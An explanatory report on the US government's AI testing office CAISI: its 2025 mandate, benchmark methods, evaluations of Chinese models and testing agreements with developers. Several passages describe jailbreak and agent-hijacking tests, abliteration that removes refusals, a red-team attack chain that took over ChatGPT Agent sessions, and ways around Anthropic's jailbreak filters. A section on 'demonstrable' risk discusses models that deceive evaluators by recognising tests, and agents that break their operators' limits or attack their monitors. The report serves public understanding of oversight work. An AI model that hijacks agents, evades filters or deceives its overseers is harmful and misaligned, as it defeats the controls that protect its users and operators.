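# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: its 2025 turn to national-security testing and its evaluations of Chinese AI models

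## What is CAISI, and what does it do when it evaluates a model?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. NIST develops test methods and technical standards, but it is not a regulator, so industry adopts most of them voluntarily. Since 2025, CAISI has focused on national-security risks and has published a series of evaluations of models from developers in the People's Republic of China (PRC).

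NIST does not pick all of its own work. Congressional mandates, executive orders and federal policy drive its AI programme, along with the needs of industry and researchers, according to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). A new president can therefore redirect the programme, and that is what happened to CAISI. NIST founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after a directive from President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes its original purpose: together with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners, the institute was to develop benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote good practice. President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave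 it its new name and a narrower mission. (Since autumn 2026 it has had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it published its evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI.)

The office has never had the power to stop a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the current name, says that it makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, leads unclassified evaluations of models, assesses foreign systems, and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The page lists no power to license, veto or fine. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Trump administration was considering government "pre-clearance" of new models,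 meaning official approval before release. CAISI's influence depends on whether others act on its findings. A developer may fix a weakness, or a federal agency may decide against buying a product. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to support evaluation during purchasing.

Only a small part of this work is public. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has published a handful of evaluations of Chinese models.

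### One test, step by step

An evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, usually to compare it with other models. Most of CAISI's published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some are close to school exams. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can mark the answers.

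Other benchmarks are closer to real work. One is SWE-Bench Verified, which CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the benchmark consists of 489 real problems from 12 popular software projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a written report of a change that a user wants. It has to find the relevant files and edit them. Test programs then run against the edited code, and the score is the percentage that pass.

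A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs additional software, called a scaffold, to do things like open a file. CAISI used a simple scaffold, the ReAct agent in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The scaffold runs a loop in which the model writes some reasoning and a command, the software executes the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is called an agent.

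The loop has to end somewhere, and here CAISI set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per problem. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. CAISI counts the different kinds at different rates:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material. Because each turn of the loop sends the whole conversation through the model again, its total input might reach 8 million tokens. The agent has then used 200,000 + 92,000 + 160,000 = 452,000 of its budget and has about a tenth left. An agent that runs out of budget before finishing the repair fails that problem, even if a few more steps would have been enough.

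GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0, where 2.0 is the standard error. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem drawn at random from a large pool and attempts *n* such problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.753 and *n* = 489, this is 0.0195, or 2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 71 to 79.

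Standard errors matter when comparing models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 73.6 ± 2.8 on the same benchmark, 1.7 points below GLM-5.2. That gap is smaller than either model's standard error, so it doesn't show which model is better. Opus 4.8, from the US company Anthropic, scored 87.1 ± 1.5, nearly 12 points above GLM-5.2. That gap is almost five times the standard error of the difference, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

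The uncertainty an error bar should cover depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, summarises a NIST publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on a wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy because it treats the 489 problems as a sample. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is the model's own variation between runs, and the interval should be narrower. Neither interval shows whether repairs to a dozen well-known projects are a fair sample of software engineering as a whole.

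Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that CAISI's draft guidance recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less suited to tasks that are subjective, that keep changing, or in which a person works alongside the model. They are close to ideal for code that either passes or fails its tests, but far from ideal for measuring how much a model would help a particular person do harm.

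### Why the same model gets different scores

CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It thinks this is probably due to differences in the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any task), the scaffold and the token budget, which affect the result but are not part of the model.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested mathematics with a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which makes the model give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. On each of the three mathematics benchmarks, the best and worst of the five models compared were less than 4 points apart. So the prompt made more difference than the choice between a Chinese model and the strongest American ones, at least on tests that all five had nearly mastered.

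The precision of the numbers inside a model can also vary. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with 16 bits for each number, but seems to serve its customers a compressed 8-bit version, which is cheaper to run and may be slightly worse. CAISI tested the 8-bit version. It then checked its installation by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two other benchmarks. This was a sensible precaution because bad configuration can make a capable model look weak.

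Comparisons within one CAISI report, where the models share a scaffold and a budget, are therefore more informative than comparisons between CAISI's figure for one model and a developer's figure for another. Even in a shared set-up, a plain ReAct loop may suit some models better than others, and a developer who has tuned a scaffold to its own model will usually get more out of that model than a shared scaffold does.

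### What a model can do, and what its safeguards stop

The tests described so far measure capability, or what the model can do when it tries. Safeguard tests measure what the model or its provider will refuse to do. The two need opposite conditions because refusals, which safeguard tests are meant to measure, distort capability tests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, a capability test records a failure, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill.

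Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. System-level safeguards are separate programs that the provider runs around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off. According to Edwards, developers often supply models with reduced safeguards for this purpose. For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the system-level safeguards back on to match what the public gets. The model-level safeguards stayed active for every model in all the tests, so a capability score could still be somewhat too low if a model refused a task.

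CAISI used one benchmark, ExploitBench, to test both capability and safeguards. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The capability score is the share of 16 possible achievements that the model reaches across all the flaws, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. For the safeguard test, CAISI ran the public versions of the models on 10 of the tasks and counted how many messages each one completed, up to a maximum of 300, before the model or its filters refused to continue. A higher count means a more permissive model.

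Other safeguard tests are simpler. CAISI has a private set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, because many security tasks can be legitimate. It gives the model each request first on its own and then with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. A similar set of sensitive biological questions measures whether the model complies and how much detail it gives. The test does not measure accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one. CAISI tests separately for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an agent will read, and the agent obeys them instead of its user's.

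How much a safeguard result means depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and offer the model as a service, where they can add filters or cut off an account. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model without a commercial provider, adapt it to a particular task and remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains. One method of removal, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CAISI tested safeguards only with prompts, so it describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

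Open weights also change how CAISI tests a model. CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. It downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers, which required no cooperation from either company. The results for those models therefore apply to the downloaded versions. Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test, may behave differently, particularly on security and safeguards.

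The American scores come from versions without their usual filters, which the public cannot use, while the GLM-5.2 score comes from a model that anyone can download. This difference is easy to miss in the capability charts. The comparison fairly shows which country's developers have built the more capable model, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker can get, and that attacker may find the weaker model more useful.

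### The published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI first evaluated Chinese models in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models (those among the most capable in existence when released) from China and publish the results. That first report was also the broadest, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Later reports have tended to cover less. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still included censorship and adoption, but the two most recent evaluations cover only cyber capabilities.

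One of those two, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared after Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 but before the planned release of its weights. CAISI published the latest, an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). NIST lists no later CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model.

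| Date | Model | Developer | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Performance, including cyber and software engineering; cost; agent hijacking; jailbreaks; Chinese Communist Party narratives; adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics; censorship in four languages; adoption |
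| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning; cost |
| 8 July 2026 (published 17 July) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Overall capability; cyber; agent hijacking; cyber and biology safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber only, jointly with UK AISI |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Cyber only |

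## What did the government ask of CAISI in 2025?

CAISI's current mandate comes from two documents. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick listed the renamed office's tasks. Seven weeks later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a government-wide strategy that covers topics from power supply to deepfakes in court. CAISI appears in seventeen of its recommendations.

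### Lutnick's list

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from such standards. In the next sentence, he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint is also hard to apply to the Safety Institute, which had no regulatory power.

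CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. With the rest of NIST, it is to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This is ordinary NIST work except for the focus on security. The statement uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. Security usually means protection against hostile actors, while safety also covers accidents and unintended harms.

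Lutnick also asked for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators (the next section explains their terms) and for unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. He told CAISI to concentrate these evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not define "demonstrable".

He also asked CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. For these purposes, a model can matter because it is capable and widely used, even if it isn't dangerous, so CAISI's reports on Chinese models include download counts as well as attack scores.

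Separately, CAISI is to assess the dangers of using adversaries' systems by looking for security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model by its developer and triggered by a particular input. Lutnick did not define "malign foreign influence" either. He told CAISI to develop and run its evaluations with other agencies. Since CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, work that needs secret weapons data presumably falls to partners such as the defence and energy departments.

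CAISI's last task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. This advocacy fits awkwardly with its other tasks. CAISI also measures how American models compare with Chinese ones, and foreign governments have reason to remember its advocacy role when they read its results. Lutnick added that CAISI would work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of his department that runs export controls. An estimate of how far Chinese developers lag behind is useful to that bureau, whether or not it is relevant to safety.

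### The Action Plan's seventeen recommendations

The plan's introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios (the President's science adviser), David Sacks (his AI and crypto adviser) and Marco Rubio (his national security adviser). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's text. The table lists every recommendation that names CAISI. One recommendation appears word for word under both national-security evaluation and biosecurity, so it takes up two of the sixteen rows.

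| Subject | Recommendation | CAISI's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free speech | Study frontier models from China for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish evaluations "as appropriate" | Leads |
| Adoption | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | One of five bodies |
| Interpretability, control, robustness | Start a research programme | Partner; the Pentagon's research agency DARPA leads |
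| Interpretability, control, robustness | Run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems | One of several organisers |
| Evaluation ecosystem | Publish guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations | Shares the task with the rest of NIST |
| Evaluation ecosystem | Hold meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year | Convenes |
| Protecting American AI | Help developers guard against hackers and insiders | Joint lead |
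| Data centres | Write standards for high-security AI data centres | Joins through NIST |
| Critical infrastructure | Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Partner; Homeland Security leads |
| Secure design | Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Adviser |
| Incident response | Bring AI into the standards and methods of incident-response teams | Leads with the rest of NIST |
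| Incident response | Revise the federal cyber-incident playbooks | Agencies' security officers are to consult it |
| National-security evaluation | Evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers | Leads |
| National-security evaluation | Evaluate adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence, and compare capabilities and adoption | Leads |
| National-security evaluation | Recruit leading AI researchers | One of several employers |
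| National-security evaluation; biosecurity | Build and maintain national-security evaluations | Works with security agencies and research institutions |

The White House repeated much of what Lutnick had said but added a reason for testing American models. It argued that because America leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. How soon depends on the capability lag, the time between the release of a US model and a Chinese one that scores about the same. If the lag is eight months and CAISI finds a dangerous skill in an American model, defenders have roughly eight months before a Chinese developer may offer a model with that skill. The argument assumes that Chinese models gain skills in about the same order as American ones.

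The plan's recommendation on Communist Party positions made "malign foreign influence" more specific. It appears in the chapter on free speech, which also calls for the government to buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". Lutnick's statement has no equivalent recommendation. The test differs from the others because a model that repeats Beijing's account of Taiwan does not threaten network security, and because the evaluator has to decide which answers count as propaganda.

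The research programme goes furthest beyond Lutnick's list. Interpretability research studies why a model produces a given output, and control research studies how to keep a system within limits even when it does not behave as intended. AI safety researchers have long been interested in both. The White House justified them on military grounds, arguing that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. DARPA leads the programme, so CAISI may contribute without making this research part of its own evaluations.

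The chapter on evaluation also covers uses outside national security. The White House described evaluations as a way to measure AI reliability in regulated industries and suggested that regulators might, over time, use them in applying existing law. The law firm Steptoe wrote that CAISI's findings could therefore prompt another agency to issue regulations, which CAISI itself cannot do.

### Orders and recommendations

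Lutnick's list is a department head's instruction to one of his own offices, and it phrases every item as something CAISI "will" do. It is not a statute, so it binds CAISI only as long as the secretary wants it to. A successor could replace it with another press release, much as Lutnick replaced the mandate he inherited.

The Action Plan has less formal authority. Its introduction calls its contents "policy recommendations", and every list of actions is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". President Trump's Executive Order 14179 required officials to write a plan but did not make its recommendations mandatory. Three more executive orders came out with the plan, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). They covered the ideological neutrality of models that the government buys, data-centre construction and AI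 exports, and none made CAISI's testing programme a legal duty.

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, concluded that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it. Four months later, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) called the plan a solid blueprint that still lacked authorities, detailed rules and dedicated money. They wanted the government to make CAISI its lead agency on AI risk and fund it properly.

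NIST has nevertheless treated the recommendations as assignments. CAISI responded to the plan within ten weeks of its release by publishing its first evaluation of Chinese models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST presented new guidance on AI incidents as progress on another recommendation.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The recommendation is addressed to NIST as a whole and does not name CAISI. NIST's notice to readers says that the plan "tasked" it with the change, though the plan only recommended it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,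 pointed out that the request about misinformation does not match the framework's text. The requests about climate change and diversity are easier to connect with the text, which counts the environment and the planet among the things that AI can harm and lists fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system.

More than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress. It had meanwhile started on a companion guide for critical infrastructure operators, with a concept note in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still test for bias if NIST deleted the topic, but they would lose an official reason to do so.

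### What changed from the 2024 strategy

The U.S. Department of Commerce released the Safety Institute's strategy in May 2024, under President Biden. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and coordination that safety work needs. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said "Safety fosters innovation" and wanted the rules for AI to be written by societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust. She also planned a global network of safety institutes.

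| | Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dropped** | Safety as the condition for beneficial AI | Innovation first, with security as the limit |
| | Human rights as a reason for shared international rules | No mention in Lutnick's list |
| | Leadership of a global network of safety institutes | Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |
| | Watermarking, to tell synthetic content from real | No mention in Lutnick's list; the Action Plan gives deepfake forensics to NIST |
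| **Kept** | Tests of advanced models | The same, narrowed to national-security risks |
| | Voluntary cooperation with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements |
| | Guidelines and measurement science | The same, framed around security |
| **Added** | | Comparison of US and adversary systems |
| | | Foreign adoption and international competition |
| | | Backdoors, malign influence and Communist Party positions |
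| | | Promotion of US dominance in AI standards |

The "kept" rows cover most of a tester's daily work, while the changes concern why the office tests and whose models it tests. The narrowing to cyber, biological and chemical risks was less abrupt than it looks, because the Safety Institute's last draft guidelines on misuse, which NIST published before the renaming, already had appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. CAISI also continued to cooperate internationally, assessing Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI.

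### What counts as a demonstrable risk?

The word could mean that the harm has already happened, that a test today can show the danger, or only that some evidence points to it. Which meaning CAISI adopts determines what its testers work on.

Cyberattack skill is relatively easy to test. In a benchmark such as ExploitBench, an attack either runs or fails, and a model without the skill will hardly ever succeed by accident. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model can write such attacks. If a skilled model succeeds in 60% of attempts and an unskilled one in 1%, a single success raises the probability to (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 76%. A success is evidence of capability, but the risk also depends on who has the model and how quickly people install patches.

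The risk from biological weapons is harder to demonstrate because nobody can give a model to a would-be attacker and see whether they produce a pathogen. Testers instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or practical work with harmless organisms, which don't measure the danger directly. Lutnick nonetheless gave biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks, so the term must include risks inferred from substitutes, though it leaves open how good the substitute must be. CAISI's published biology test for GLM-5.2 found the model permissive, but it did not check accuracy and so fell short of showing that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

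The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It made the recommendation because AI "could" open new routes to harmful pathogens, without waiting for a demonstration that it had.

A model that might one day deceive its overseers is the hardest to test, because if it recognises an evaluation and tries to pass, it will behave as a harmless one does. Suppose again that testers start from 5%, now for the chance that a model would deceive them when it mattered. If harmless models pass the test 99% of the time and deceptive ones 95%, a pass lowers the probability only to 4.8%. Testers would learn more from a failure, which would show that the model deceives someone in a scenario they have constructed.

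"Demonstrable", then, can usefully be read to mean that someone can now run a test whose result would depend on whether the risk is real. Cyber skill meets this standard, biological risk meets it partly, and future deception barely does. Lutnick's wording does not quite exclude deception, since "such as" leaves his list open, but by "covert, malicious behavior" he meant behavior that a developer might have planted in an adversary's system. The Action Plan addresses deception through research on interpretability and control, and its introduction includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

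Egan and colleagues think that a strict demand for evidence is dangerous. They argue that AI moves faster than policy and protective measures take time to build, so a government that waits for a threat to materialise will act too late. A disaster could also set the industry back for decades, they add, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. But they accept the other side's best argument, that the country should not base policy only on speculative fears. The disagreement is mostly about which mistake is worse, and testing is among the less expensive ways to guard against being wrong. If CAISI tests for a danger that does not exist, the government loses some staff time and computing. An unnecessary regulation would cost far more, so the case for limiting rules to demonstrable risks is stronger than the case for limiting research to them.

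By October 2026 CAISI had moved closer to the third case. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary practices that CAISI published with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA for a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and so breaks the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked or that carry a deliberate backdoor. An agent can break its limits without hiding anything, but some of the advice clearly concerns concealment. The agencies advise developers to treat an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the software that monitors it, and not to retrain after an incident in a way that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. That advice makes sense only if developers should prepare for deception before anyone has demonstrated it in a particular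 model.

### A retreat from safety, or the same work under a new name?

Carvao (2025) returned to the subject a month after the renaming and took a firmer view. He saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness, and he argued that names matter because the way officials describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose. A comparison with the 2024 strategy supports his view that the purpose changed. The office's purpose no longer includes human rights or the principle that safety comes first, and the office now has a duty to lobby against foreign regulation.

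Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* gave a milder reading, describing an office that would continue to develop guidance and run tests, with a lighter approach to regulation and a new international role. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was "particularly excited" about the Action Plan's section on national-security evaluation. The new mandate kept much of what was wanted by people who worried mainly about catastrophic misuse, and it gave a Republican administration its own reasons to fund the work.

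CAISI's record after June 2025 fits this reading better than it fits the word "retreat". CAISI held three workshops that year on monitoring AI systems after their release, and NIST (2026) published the results in March 2026, including calls for field studies and incident tracking. Such monitoring is not on Lutnick's list and is not limited to national security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST's road map for AI incidents also considers guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions, in addition to attacks.

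CAISI can write guidelines and hold workshops without anyone's permission, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Lutnick kept that arrangement.

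## What do developers agree to when they let CAISI test their models?

A developer that signs with CAISI agrees to give it access to new models before and after release, and to let CAISI staff attack those models in ways that the company's terms of service prohibit for ordinary customers. In return, CAISI privately tells the developer what it finds. The terms that NIST has described do not require the developer to fix anything.

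Outsiders know these terms from press releases, a NIST slide and accounts by two of the companies. NIST's announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, so they leave out details such as how long before release a developer must provide a model.

### From two companies to five

The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart,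 now UK AISI. A memorandum of understanding records the parties' intentions, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these two as not legally binding.

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that those with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. NIST did not say which clauses had changed, but the stated purpose had shifted from safety research in 2024 to national-security testing and a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" in 2026. Access to American models also helps CAISI assess that competition, because it measures Chinese models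 against them.

NIST said in 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. Its 2024 release mentioned neither. Classified settings matter most for tests involving weapons. For example, an expert testing whether a model can fill a gap in a nuclear design can't type the question into a company's ordinary online service, because the question itself may contain a secret. The model has to run on a network that the government has cleared for such information.

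In March, NIST (2026) summarised the memoranda on one slide for its advisory committee. Developers give CAISI privileged access to their models before and after release, and CAISI shares its results with them in confidence. Developers also waive their terms of service so that CAISI staff can jailbreak the models and probe for security flaws. The slide listed "3 MOUs with Frontier labs", although NIST had announced only two by then. The wording is ambiguous, but a third company may have signed before the public heard of it.

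CAISI has separate agreements with organisations that build tests or study AI, including the non-profit evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. These agreements give it private benchmarks and commercial data on how AI is spreading. CAISI may therefore test a company's model with questions that neither the company nor CAISI wrote.

Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that on 11 May, six days after the announcement was released, its link led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's website. The Commerce Department removed the text without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. After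 the White House reportedly halted CAISI's publications in June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also reported that the office was expected to keep evaluating models internally.

### Who else in the government takes part

CAISI draws on other agencies' expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the founding members:

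- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, one of which is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as PNNL (2024) announced
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cybersecurity agency CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

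By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers. Besides the three examples in Lutnick's mandate, it covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop benchmarks and assess risks together, and they run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across the government may join a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. According to the March slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national-security agencies to use in their own work. A developer that deals with CAISI is therefore also dealing indirectly with the NSA, which defends American networks and spies on foreign ones. The NSA would be interested in proof that a model is good at finding software flaws for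 both purposes. It is unclear from NIST's summaries whether a developer can keep its results from particular taskforce members.

Agencies now also test models together outside the taskforce. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber skills, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

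### One test, from hand-over to repair

The best-documented test under these agreements was of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test.

OpenAI began by giving CAISI early access, which let the team learn how the system was built. The company did not say how long this lasted or what limits it set. CAISI then red-teamed the public release and found two new security weaknesses. It first judged them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but later found that it could bypass those protections by combining the weaknesses with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

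CAISI reported the problem at once, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Neither OpenAI nor NIST has described CAISI's report, said whether other American agencies joined the test, or said whether the findings went to the taskforce. The public learned of the episode on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI published its account. The delay was reasonable, since describing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers, but OpenAI was still the one to disclose the problem after the repair.

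CAISI found these weaknesses after release, although the agreements are best known for giving it access before release. OpenAI has argued that continuing collaborations can be more productive than one-off tests before a launch.

Anthropic's work with the US and UK governments is an example of what developers can share with testers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions before Anthropic released them with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so testers could build an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. It also gave them descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and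 the detailed rules on what the filters should block.

Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores. An outside attacker learns only that a filter has blocked a request. A tester who sees the score fall from, say, 0.9 to 0.6 after a change in wording knows that the change helped, even though the request was still blocked, and so needs far fewer attempts to find a gap. But a weakness found this way may be much harder for a real attacker to reach.

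The testers found several ways around the early classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and redesigned its safeguard architecture after one jailbreak worked across many kinds of harmful request.

### What the companies credit to CAISI

NIST's three-paragraph account of these events, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's research and evaluations, done in partnership with UK AISI, and refers readers to the companies' websites for details.

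Those details make it hard to tell what CAISI contributed. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" without saying which country's team found what. But OpenAI credits CAISI with the ChatGPT Agent attack and UK AISI with more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse. For the biological misuse work, OpenAI gave the British team models with some protections removed and prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met OpenAI's staff about once a week between May and August 2025.

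Transformer reported that the 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which describe each model's tests and risks, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names CAISI as an outside evaluator of its models, alongside UK AISI and METR, but doesn't include results.

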